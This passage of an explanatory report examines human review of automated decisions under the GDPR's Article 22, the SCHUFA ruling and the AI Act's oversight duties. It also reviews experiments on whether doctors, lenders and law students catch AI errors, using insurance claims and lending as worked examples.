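The judges reached their conclusion without examining what the bank's staff did with OQ's application. The data protection authorities' test is about the reviewer, whereas the SCHUFA ruling depended on how closely lenders followed the score. A bank's loan officers could have full authority to approve applicants with low scores and still refuse nearly all of them. The score might then be an automated decision despite the officers' authority.

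### What this means for an insurer that buys scores

SCHUFA was about lending, and no insurer was a party, but Article 22 is not limited to credit. Insurers also buy scores from outside companies, for instance to detect fraud. The law firm Bristows, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, notes that the judgment extended Article 22 to service providers that generate a score.

If a vendor scores car insurance claims for signs of fraud, and an insurer refuses 960 of every 1,000 claims above a certain score, the vendor may itself be making automated decisions, because the refusal rate is close to the "almost all cases" of SCHUFA. The vendor would then need an exception. It is unlikely to have explicit consent from claimants who have never heard of it, and a suitable national law may not exist. The contract exception covers contracts between the person and "a data controller", meaning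 an organisation that determines why and how to use the data. The vendor might argue that the insurer's policy is such a contract, but it would still have to show that automated scoring was necessary.

The vendor would also have to explain the logic of its score to claimants who asked. An insurer would be wise to settle this before it buys the software, because claimants will probably complain to the insurer first. The Working Party accepts that the GDPR gives trade secrets some protection but says that organisations cannot use them as an excuse to refuse information altogether.

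Now suppose the insurer refuses only 300 of the 1,000 high-scoring claims, after its staff have inspected the cars and spoken to the claimants. The score prompts an investigation but does not settle the result, so it would be hard to say that the insurer "draws strongly" on it. The Court of Justice did not give a percentage at which the answer changes. An insurer unsure of its position could at least count how often a high score ends in refusal and check what else its staff relied on in those cases.

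It is also unclear whether the judges would treat an insurer's internal score as a decision distinct from the claims handler's. Their concern about a gap arose from a case with three separate parties, in which SCHUFA produced scores on its own account. Many software vendors, however, process data only on an insurer's instructions, and some insurers build their own models. Either way, the insurer is responsible for both the score and the refusal, so the claimant has one organisation to ask for an explanation.

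The two tests could also produce different results for the same insurer. If a fraud score is very accurate, careful claims handlers will refuse nearly every claim it flags. Their review counts as real under the data protection authorities' standard, but the pattern of results resembles that in SCHUFA. An insurer in this position should keep evidence of what its handlers did, though that evidence might not take the vendor outside Article 22.

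### The proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would change Article 22, but the EU had not adopted the change as of December 2026. The proposal is part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The package's separate amendments to the AI Act, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems, have become law.

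The Commission wanted to replace the "right not to be subject to" automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make such decisions only in the three permitted situations. It also wanted the contract exception to apply even if a person could have made the decision. The second change matters more for insurers. A claimant can currently argue that automation was unnecessary because the insurer had staff who could have read the file, but that argument would fail under the Commission's wording.

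The Council, which represents the member states, first dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed their removal from an early Council text. By April a milder version of the changes had appeared. The note in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains that the new text kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions, but clarified in a recital, part of the law's explanatory preamble, that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if software is not the only way to make it.

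The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), from June, includes the same clarification and adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive. The proposed changes would not change the paragraphs on human intervention and health data, so a customer could still demand human intervention after an automated refusal, and a health insurer would still need explicit consent or a suitable law.

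The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can start once the European Parliament agrees its own, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February. The Parliament's position is hard to predict. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that tracks the reform.

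Supporters of the change argue for legal certainty. An insurer can reasonably want to know whether it may automate simple claims without first proving that no employee could handle them. The Commission also maintains that the package as a whole is not meant to weaken protection. Some business groups think the Council has retreated too far on data protection generally. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, says the package has taken a step in the wrong direction. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) says the reform "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and leaves more to regulators who already interpret the GDPR too strictly. The April compromise on Article 22 fits that description fairly well, because its main clarification is in a recital.

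EDRi, in *The Digital Omnibus*, calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions and describes the Commission's proposal as an attempt to weaken it. A European Trade Union Institute study, reported by Turki (2026) in *Digitaler Omnibus*, concludes that the wider package would weaken workers' data protection rights.

A rule that lets insurers openly refuse simple claims by software, with a proper review on request, would give them less reason to employ token reviewers. But it would harm people who are wrongly refused and do not ask for a review. Suppose software refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly, and one in ten of the wrongly refused claimants asks for a review. Even a perfect reviewer would correct only five mistakes. A careful reviewer who read every file before the refusals went out could have caught many of the other 45, though a token reviewer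 would have caught none.

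## 2019 to 2027: human oversight in the EU AI Act

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the AI Act regulates the software itself, whether or not a person makes the final decision. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer that uses the system must assign suitable staff to oversee it.

### From ethics guidelines to law

The European Commission's expert group on AI set out an early version of these duties in its ethics guidelines, published in April 2019. The group put human agency and oversight first among its seven requirements for trustworthy AI. It thought that letting a person intervene in every decision was often neither possible nor desirable, and accepted monitoring of the whole system as another form of oversight.

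The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and its draft already mentioned automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier found little in the legislative record to explain why lawmakers named this bias and no other. They know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. In an opinion they quote, the European Parliament warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, cited experiments, and called for training and safe design to "overcome" the problem. The final text of the Act contains no such explanation.

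The 2021 proposal would have required deployers, which it called "users", to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. It mentioned the competence, training and authority of the people overseeing the system only in its preamble. The final Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority. It also requires deployers to tell people when they are subject to a high-risk system.

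### What providers must build or specify

The current wording is in *Article 14*, part of the European Commission's online edition of the Act. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A lending tool that unfairly refuses older applicants would pose such a risk, even if it made the bank money.

Oversight must also suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A tool that refuses loans by itself needs stronger measures than one that sorts files for loan officers. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it might block the system from issuing a refusal until a loan officer has opened the file, or instruct the bank to have a second officer review every application that narrowly missed the cutoff.

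Such instructions could matter more to an applicant than Article 14. Deployers must use the system as the provider instructs, so if the instructions require a person to confirm every refusal, the bank must arrange that. If they require only a monthly check of refusal rates, perhaps nobody will open the applicant's file. The provider therefore has much influence over how many cases people review, and its interest in selling software to banks gives it a reason not to require too much review.

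### Five abilities, applied to a credit score

Assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use under the Act (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). Suppose a bank buys a tool that scores loan applicants from 0 to 1,000 and recommends approval or refusal. Article 14 requires the provider to supply the tool in a way that enables the bank's overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

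Overseers must be able to understand what the tool can and cannot do, and to watch for faults. If the provider trained it mostly on data about salaried employees, overseers need to know that it may misjudge a self-employed builder with an irregular income. They also need figures that would reveal a fault, such as the refusal rate. A jump from 20% to 35% in a week could mean that the tool has stopped receiving income data.

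The people overseeing an AI system must be able to remain aware of automation bias. The provider could put a warning on the screen or, at much greater cost, hide the recommendation until the loan officer has recorded an opinion. Article 14 mentions neither method.

Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. A loan officer who sees a score of 620 might think it means a 62% chance of repayment. If 92 of every 100 applicants with that score repay, the officer needs to know that, and it would also help to see what lowered this applicant's score.

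The people overseeing an AI tool must be able to set it aside in any particular situation. A loan officer might decide not to use it for someone who has just moved to the country and has no credit history there. The officer might also override a recommended refusal by approving the loan, or reverse a refusal that the bank has already sent.

Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the tool's operation or stop it safely. For a lending tool, stopping safely presumably means that new applications wait for a loan officer rather than being refused by default.

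The provider has only to make overriding possible, and whether anyone does it depends largely on the bank.

### What deployers must do

The European Commission's *Article 26*, from the same online edition, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". A clerk who does not understand the score, or who is not allowed to change the result, would not meet this requirement. The article does not mention workload, but "support" could reasonably include enough time, which a loan officer with one minute for each file does not have.

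Deployers otherwise remain free to organise their own staff. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and promptly inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. They must report serious incidents immediately.

The Act treats banks and insurers as having met their monitoring duty if they comply with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. This spares them a second set of procedures, but the quality of the monitoring then depends on rules that lawmakers did not write specifically for AI. The concession does not cover the requirement that overseers have competence and authority, and its wording does not mention the duty to suspend a dangerous system.

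Deployers must keep any of the system's automatically generated logs that they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other laws, particularly on data protection, may set a different period. Financial institutions must keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

Six months of logs would not be enough for a bank that wants to learn how its overrides turned out. The logs may also omit the most important details of a review. They might record that an officer confirmed a refusal after nine seconds, but not which documents the officer read.

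A deployer that uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them that it is using the system, but it does not have to say whether a person reviewed their file. Someone who suspects a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, one of the public bodies that enforce the Act. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* also lists a right to an explanation of individual decisions based on high-risk systems.

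### No general duty to review every decision

Remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, is the only use for which the Act requires people to confirm a system's output before anyone acts on it. At least two competent people must separately verify a match. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate.

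For credit scores and insurance, the law requires that oversight be possible and that capable people be responsible for it. It does not require case review, although lawmakers evidently knew how to write such a rule. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties for ineffective oversight, similarly interprets Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, but not that they be present.

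Suppose the bank's tool automatically refuses 3,000 applicants a month. Two trained officers monitor the refusal rate, check 60 of the files at random and can reverse any refusal. Nobody looks at the other 2,940 files, but this arrangement might well satisfy Articles 14 and 26 if the provider's instructions allow it.

The bank would still need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR, which the AI Act leaves intact. In 2021 the EU's data protection authorities suggested that qualified human oversight under the AI Act could help ensure respect for Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier, writing after the SCHUFA judgment, are more doubtful. They argue that a deployer can meet its oversight duties and still make automated decisions if it relies heavily on a score. They also think SCHUFA's own scoring system probably does not count as AI under the Act.

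Adding a reviewer with real influence can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it generally does not exempt a firm from the AI Act. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose.

The Act partly exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, including some that check a completed human assessment and are not meant to replace or influence it without proper human review. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but must document its reasoning and register the system. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a tool meant only to support a reviewer can still influence the reviewer's decision, and that Article 14 does not apply once the provider has claimed the exemption. They want providers to check their safeguards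 against automation bias before claiming it. Credit scoring systems are unlikely to qualify, because the Act denies the exemption to systems that profile individuals.

### Penalties and the delay to December 2027

Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The limit for large companies is the higher of the two, so a bank with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower limit, which now also applies to slightly larger companies called "small mid-caps". A small mid-cap software provider with a turnover of €100 million could be fined at most €3 million. Member states set the detailed rules on penalties, which may include warnings.

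No authority can yet fine a company for breaching Article 14 or 26. Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Lawmakers said they postponed the rules mainly because technical standards and other guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. They argued that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much.

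Some systems may remain outside the rules for much longer. The rules will cover a system that was on the market or in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that lawfully sells one copy of a scoring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it, unchanged, to other banks after December without meeting the oversight requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but private banks and insurers have no such deadline.

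This exemption spares companies from rebuilding systems they bought in good faith, but it also gives providers a reason to rush a product out and then leave it unchanged. Its effect will depend on what counts as a significant change of design. Providers update AI products often, so if retraining on new data counted, many exemptions would end quickly.

Since February 2025, providers and deployers of AI systems have had to attend to their staff's "AI literacy", even if the system is not high-risk. This duty therefore also applies to an insurer that uses AI only for car claims. The 2026 amendment softened the duty, so companies must now take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

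*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until the oversight duties apply, contracts will determine whether human oversight is real, if anything does. A bank can insist that its supplier provide override controls and usable logs, but a rejected applicant is not a party to that contract and probably could not enforce it.

### The technical standard and the missing guidelines

Much of the practical detail should come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published such a standard in its Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to the European Parliament.

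The standard on human oversight, still a draft, is now numbered EN 18229-3. In February 2026, VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) described it as part of EN 18229-1, together with logging and transparency. By May, the draft of EN 18229-1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covered only logging. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) records that the German standards institute published the draft of EN 18229-3 on 7 August and invited comments until 7 October. Reading the draft costs at least €105.20.

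The contents list that DIN published suggests that the standard is more practical than Article 14. The list has separate headings for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, as well as for "overload and conflict" and testing for automation bias. The three general categories of oversight measure are retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. The only heading about blocking unreviewed outputs is in the part on biometric identification, so the standard seems unlikely to introduce case-by-case review for credit or insurance.

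The standard is also mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It may cover how a software company should test a screen, but it probably has less on how many files a bank should give each loan officer. The way standards bodies make such choices is disputed, and on 27 November the European Ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness about the process, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

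The European Commission's guidelines could fill some of the gaps. *Article 96* requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, and the 2026 amendment added deployers' duties under Article 26. The guidelines will also affect penalties, because member states must take them into account when they set their penalty rules.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have published guidelines on the oversight requirements. MLex's *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems* reported in November 2025 that the Commission would issue one set of guidelines on which systems are high-risk and another on how the obligations apply. The May 2026 draft covers the first topic. According to Interoperable Europe, a Commission website, guidance on complying with the high-risk requirements would follow by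 the end of 2026.

### The dispute over automation bias

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but does not specify how far the provider must reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the manual could satisfy. VDE, a German technology association, lists "prevention of automation bias" among the things oversight must ensure, which is more than the Act requires.

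The division of duties between provider and deployer adds to the problem. Psychologists have linked automation bias to software design, but also to tiredness, workload, training and whether reviewers are accountable for their decisions. The deployer controls many of these factors, yet Article 26 does not mention the bias.

| Possible cause of automation bias | Who mainly controls it | Relevant duty in the AI Act |
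|---|---|---|
| Where and how the screen shows the recommendation | Provider | Design the system for effective oversight and awareness of the bias |
| What the instructions explain about errors | Provider | Enable overseers to understand the system's limits |
| Reviewers' training | Deployer | Choose overseers with the "necessary" training |
| Number of files per reviewer | Deployer | Give "necessary" support, with no figure |
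| Whether reviewers answer for their decisions | Deployer | None stated |

A provider might warn loan officers about over-reliance, and the bank might then give each of them 300 files a day. If the officers approve whatever the tool recommends, the provider can blame the workload and the bank can blame the software. Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles can plausibly be read together, so that deployers must also make staff aware of the bias as far as they control its causes. No court has ruled on this because the duties do not apply yet.

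Proving a breach would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind. One wrongly confirmed refusal proves little, since careful officers also make mistakes. Re-creating the bank's review process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions, the information reviewers received and the time stamps on their decisions. If an officer confirmed 180 refusals at eight-second intervals, an expert could draw conclusions without knowing what the officer was thinking.

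It may also be unclear whether the decision was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from research on hiring, in which a provider treats its tool as fair if the selection rate for women is at least 80% of the rate for men. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%, so it is unfair by the provider's measure. But picking one more woman would have made the rates equal, so an employer could reasonably doubt that the result means much. European courts have also tended to judge discrimination by context more than by statistics. If people disagree about whether the tool made a mistake, it is hard to show that the overseer should have caught it.

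Lawmakers had some reason to be cautious. Researchers are still unsure what causes automation bias in high-risk uses of AI and how to correct it, and Laux and Ruschemeier accept that the Act's weak wording may reflect this uncertainty. Trying too hard to prevent the bias can also produce algorithm aversion, in which people distrust software even when it is more accurate than they are. A provider afraid of fines might show so many warnings that loan officers override sound recommendations, costing the bank money and harming some applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law may tolerate such errors so that humans keep making the decisions.

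They nevertheless find a stricter standard in the first paragraph of Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". In their view, a warning that changes nobody's behaviour therefore does not comply. This seems the better reading, because otherwise a provider could meet the requirement with a notice it knew to be useless. They would like the harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. They write that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that standards bodies will demand anything so costly.

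The draft standard has a heading on testing for automation bias, which suggests that the standards bodies may address part of the problem. A provider's test might still miss bias that arises when the deployer's staff use the system, since volunteers who see 20 files in a quiet room may not behave like loan officers at the end of a long shift.

Other critics question whether people can oversee AI systems effectively. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 assumes they can, although research has found that they often do it badly. The paper also gives reasons for keeping people involved, including dignity, accountability and public trust. Trust is a weak reason by itself, because customers who are reassured to hear that a person is involved would be just as reassured if that person were a token reviewer. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* more bluntly cites an experiment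 in which clinicians accepted an AI system's mistakes, and describes the result as the automation bias clause failing "in exactly the way the provision anticipates and cannot prevent".

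## 2021 to 2026: experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

A reviewer's power to override an AI system helps a claimant only if the reviewer notices when the system is wrong. Researchers usually test this by deliberately giving participants some wrong advice, then comparing their results with those of people who received sound advice or none. They have tested doctors, recruiters, lenders and law students, but there does not seem to be a published experiment on insurers' claims reviewers.

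### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes each to diagnose six fictional patients. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average diagnostic reasoning scores of 84.9% with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones. The averages cover all six patients, so the drop on the three flawed cases was probably larger. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the errors lowered the average even though some doctors apparently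 never saw them.

Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but even very experienced reviewers miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

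Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that other radiologists made the opposite mistake. They gave AI predictions too little weight, so the predictions did not improve their performance on average. They also treated the prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, but agreement between the two is less reassuring when both are based on the same X-ray.

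Some results are more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical language model. The cardiologists who worked with the model identified most of its fabrications, and their combined work contained fewer errors overall. In a trial of software that analyzes lung tissue, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate in only 0.6% of observations after seeing the AI's answer.

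That last figure is a share of all observations, not of the software's mistakes. Accurate software makes few mistakes, so harm will be rare even if people accept every one. An insurer could truthfully report a very low rate of harm from automation bias even if its reviewers missed most of the wrongful denials that reached them.

### Recruiters and lenders in Italy and Germany

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals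 earned more if the applicant they chose had done well.

About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third saw recommendations from "fair" software that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from software that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which software they had and warned the last group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

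The warning made little difference, since participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory software as the fair software. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair software, and they favoured men when they used the discriminatory software. The fair software did not reduce bias by nationality.

Yet when the software clearly recommended one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The software's discrimination still influenced the results, though an auditor who saw reviewers reject nearly half of its clear recommendations would probably conclude that human oversight was working well. A high override rate is weak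 evidence of good review unless someone checks which recommendations the reviewers rejected.

In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the research, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

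### Debt files, the closest match to a claims desk

Courts in Los Angeles County do work that resembles claims review. When a company sues someone over a debt and gets no reply, it can ask for a default judgment, and court staff check the file against a list of legal requirements. Only 6% of defendants in these cases respond, so usually nobody points out the company's mistakes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the court's attorneys spend four minutes on each case, and the average file has about 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 granted judgments and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum.

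They then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 files, with up to ten minutes per file. Some students worked alone, and the others used an AI tool that indicated whether the file met each requirement and quoted the passages it relied on. On the average requirement, students with the tool were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took about a quarter less time. They accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided students got right, but caught most of the tool's mistakes.

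The tool's benefit varied by type of error. In 18 of the reviews, the company had asked the court for more than it had claimed in its original complaint. Students with the tool noticed 94% of these cases, and students without it noticed 61%. Students with the tool did slightly worse at noticing faulty evidence of the debtor's address, though the difference was a single case. Most of the requirements were also factual, and a student could confirm them by finding the right page. A reviewer can check the date of a claim in the same way, but usually can't find a page that settles whether a patient needs surgery.

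The nearest evidence on underwriting comes from car loans. *Rise of the Machines* describes a randomised experiment in which an algorithm produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriters. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complicated ones. This result suggests that insurers, which often send complicated cases to staff, should check the reasonable assumption that people handle them better. The experiment does not show whether people or algorithms are better at spotting an unfair refusal, because a lender can raise its profits without treating applicants more fairly.

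### What a reviewer adds to 10,000 denials

Suppose an insurer's software recommends 10,000 denials, 800 of them wrong, and a reviewer reads every file. If the reviewer catches 25% of the wrong denials, 600 people still lose money or treatment they were entitled to. If the reviewer catches 75%, the number falls to 200.

Reviewers also reverse correct denials. If they reverse 2% of the 9,200, the insurer approves 184 claims it should have refused.

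| | Wrong denials that remain | Correct denials reversed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Reviewer catches 25% | 600 | 184 | 784 |
| Reviewer catches 75% | 200 | 184 | 384 |

Even the weaker reviewer prevents 200 wrongful denials, each of which may deprive a patient of an operation. This reviewer also wrongly approves some claims, which costs the insurer money but is less serious. An insurer that counts both kinds of error equally would see little value in the reviewer, who reads 10,000 files to reduce the total number of errors by 16. If the reviewer reversed 3% of correct denials instead of 2%, the total would rise above 800.

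When the software is more accurate, reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more correct denials to overturn by mistake. If only 100 of the 10,000 denials were wrong, a reviewer who caught 75% of them would correct 75 errors but add 198 wrongful approvals. This may help explain a finding by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited in *Humanwashing* (2026), that across more than a hundred studies, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. An insurer might cite that finding as a reason to remove its reviewers. A claimant could answer that the reviewer in this example still cut wrongful denials from 100 to 25, and that the insurer can afford the wrongful approvals.

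### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches depend on people's ability to oversee software effectively, which most research suggests they lack. People accept bad recommendations and reject good ones, and they may apply their own prejudices when they override the software. American judges, for example, have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

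His second argument is that oversight rules can make things worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that doubts an algorithm ought to improve it or stop using it, but a rule requiring a human reviewer lets the agency keep the algorithm and cite the reviewer as a safeguard. The reviewer also takes the blame when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

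Green also finds a contradiction in what courts and lawmakers ask of reviewers. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a court has no reason to use a score that can never change a sentence, and if the score can change it, the judge's independence is no longer much of a safeguard.

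He would replace these rules with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision and provide evidence that reviewers can do what the agency expects of them. The public would then have to approve the plan. Insurers are not public agencies, so public approval would be an odd fit, but a regulator could still ask for the evidence. If an insurer defends its software by promising that a doctor reads every denial, it should know how many wrongful denials its doctors catch.

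The newer experiments only partly support Green. The cardiologists and law students caught most of the mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. This evidence does not undermine his argument about legitimacy, which requires only that some institutions rely on reviewers without checking whether they are any good.

### The conditions for effective oversight

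Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, accept that the evidence is mixed and ask when oversight works. They assume its main purpose is to reduce risk and argue that a person does this effectively only if four conditions hold.

The person needs *causal power*, a real ability to change the system or its effects. A nurse whose reversals the insurer ignores lacks it. The person also needs *epistemic access*, enough knowledge to see that something is wrong and what to do about it. A third requirement is *self-control*, which includes the ability to pay attention and carry out a decision. An exhausted or very bored reviewer may lose it. The fourth is *fitting intentions*, wanting to prevent the harm.

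Intentions are easy to overlook, but a reviewer can have time, skill, information and authority and still not want to find mistakes. Sterz and colleagues warn about reviewers with conflicting roles, such as a recruiter who must guard against unfairness and pick the candidates who look strongest. A nurse who must protect patients and keep costs down has a similar conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the four conditions and suggests making the work more motivating and satisfying, so that reviewers are more likely to care about the result.

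The four conditions are a useful checklist, but Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each is enough. An insurer could give its reviewers authority, records, rest and good instructions, and they might still miss most wrongful denials, so Green's demand for evidence is still fair.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Explanations are the most popular remedy but have a poor record. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. Citations can also do harm. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a language model raised the accuracy of 46 doctors from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when doctors had been right on their own and the model gave them wrong advice, 92% of their answers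 stayed right if the advice had no citation, compared with 35% if it had one. The questions in the two groups may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not account for the whole gap.

The law students also saw citations and did well, possibly because their citations led to passages in the file they were checking, which they could read in a few seconds. Explanations seem to help when reviewers can use them to test a recommendation, and to do harm when they only make it look better supported. An insurer's software might therefore work better if it linked to the page of the medical record it relied on instead of listing reasons.

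Some researchers ask reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer. Green considers this promising, and Sterz and colleagues report that it partly counters the influence of the software's answer, although people like such systems less. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. Doctors did better either way than with conventional resources alone, so the trial doesn't show that they must always decide first. The software also saves reviewers little time if they have to form their own opinion on every file.

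Training has not solved the problem. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse when the advice was wrong. The trial had no untrained group, though, so the training may have helped somewhat. Green cites earlier research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful about training that shows people examples of the system's errors.

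Specific warnings have done better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 doctors trained in AI who diagnosed six cases, again with errors in three of ChatGPT's recommendations. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average score from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors without the warnings. The weakness is that the traffic light is also AI advice, so if all the models make the same mistake, it shows green for a wrong recommendation.

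The wording of a warning also matters. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes an experiment in which some students were told that an AI system was wrong 20% of the time, and others that it was right 80% of the time. The statements are equivalent, but students who were told the 20% error rate were less likely to follow the system's mistakes.

The cheapest way to help reviewers catch AI errors may be to make disagreement easier. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI system had extracted from company reports. Some only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to type in the right one. The extra task led people to correct fewer errors and accept more wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference, but people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Many insurers would want a written reason for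 every override. If they ask for one, they should probably ask for an equally long reason when a reviewer confirms a denial, so that the extra writing doesn't discourage overrides.

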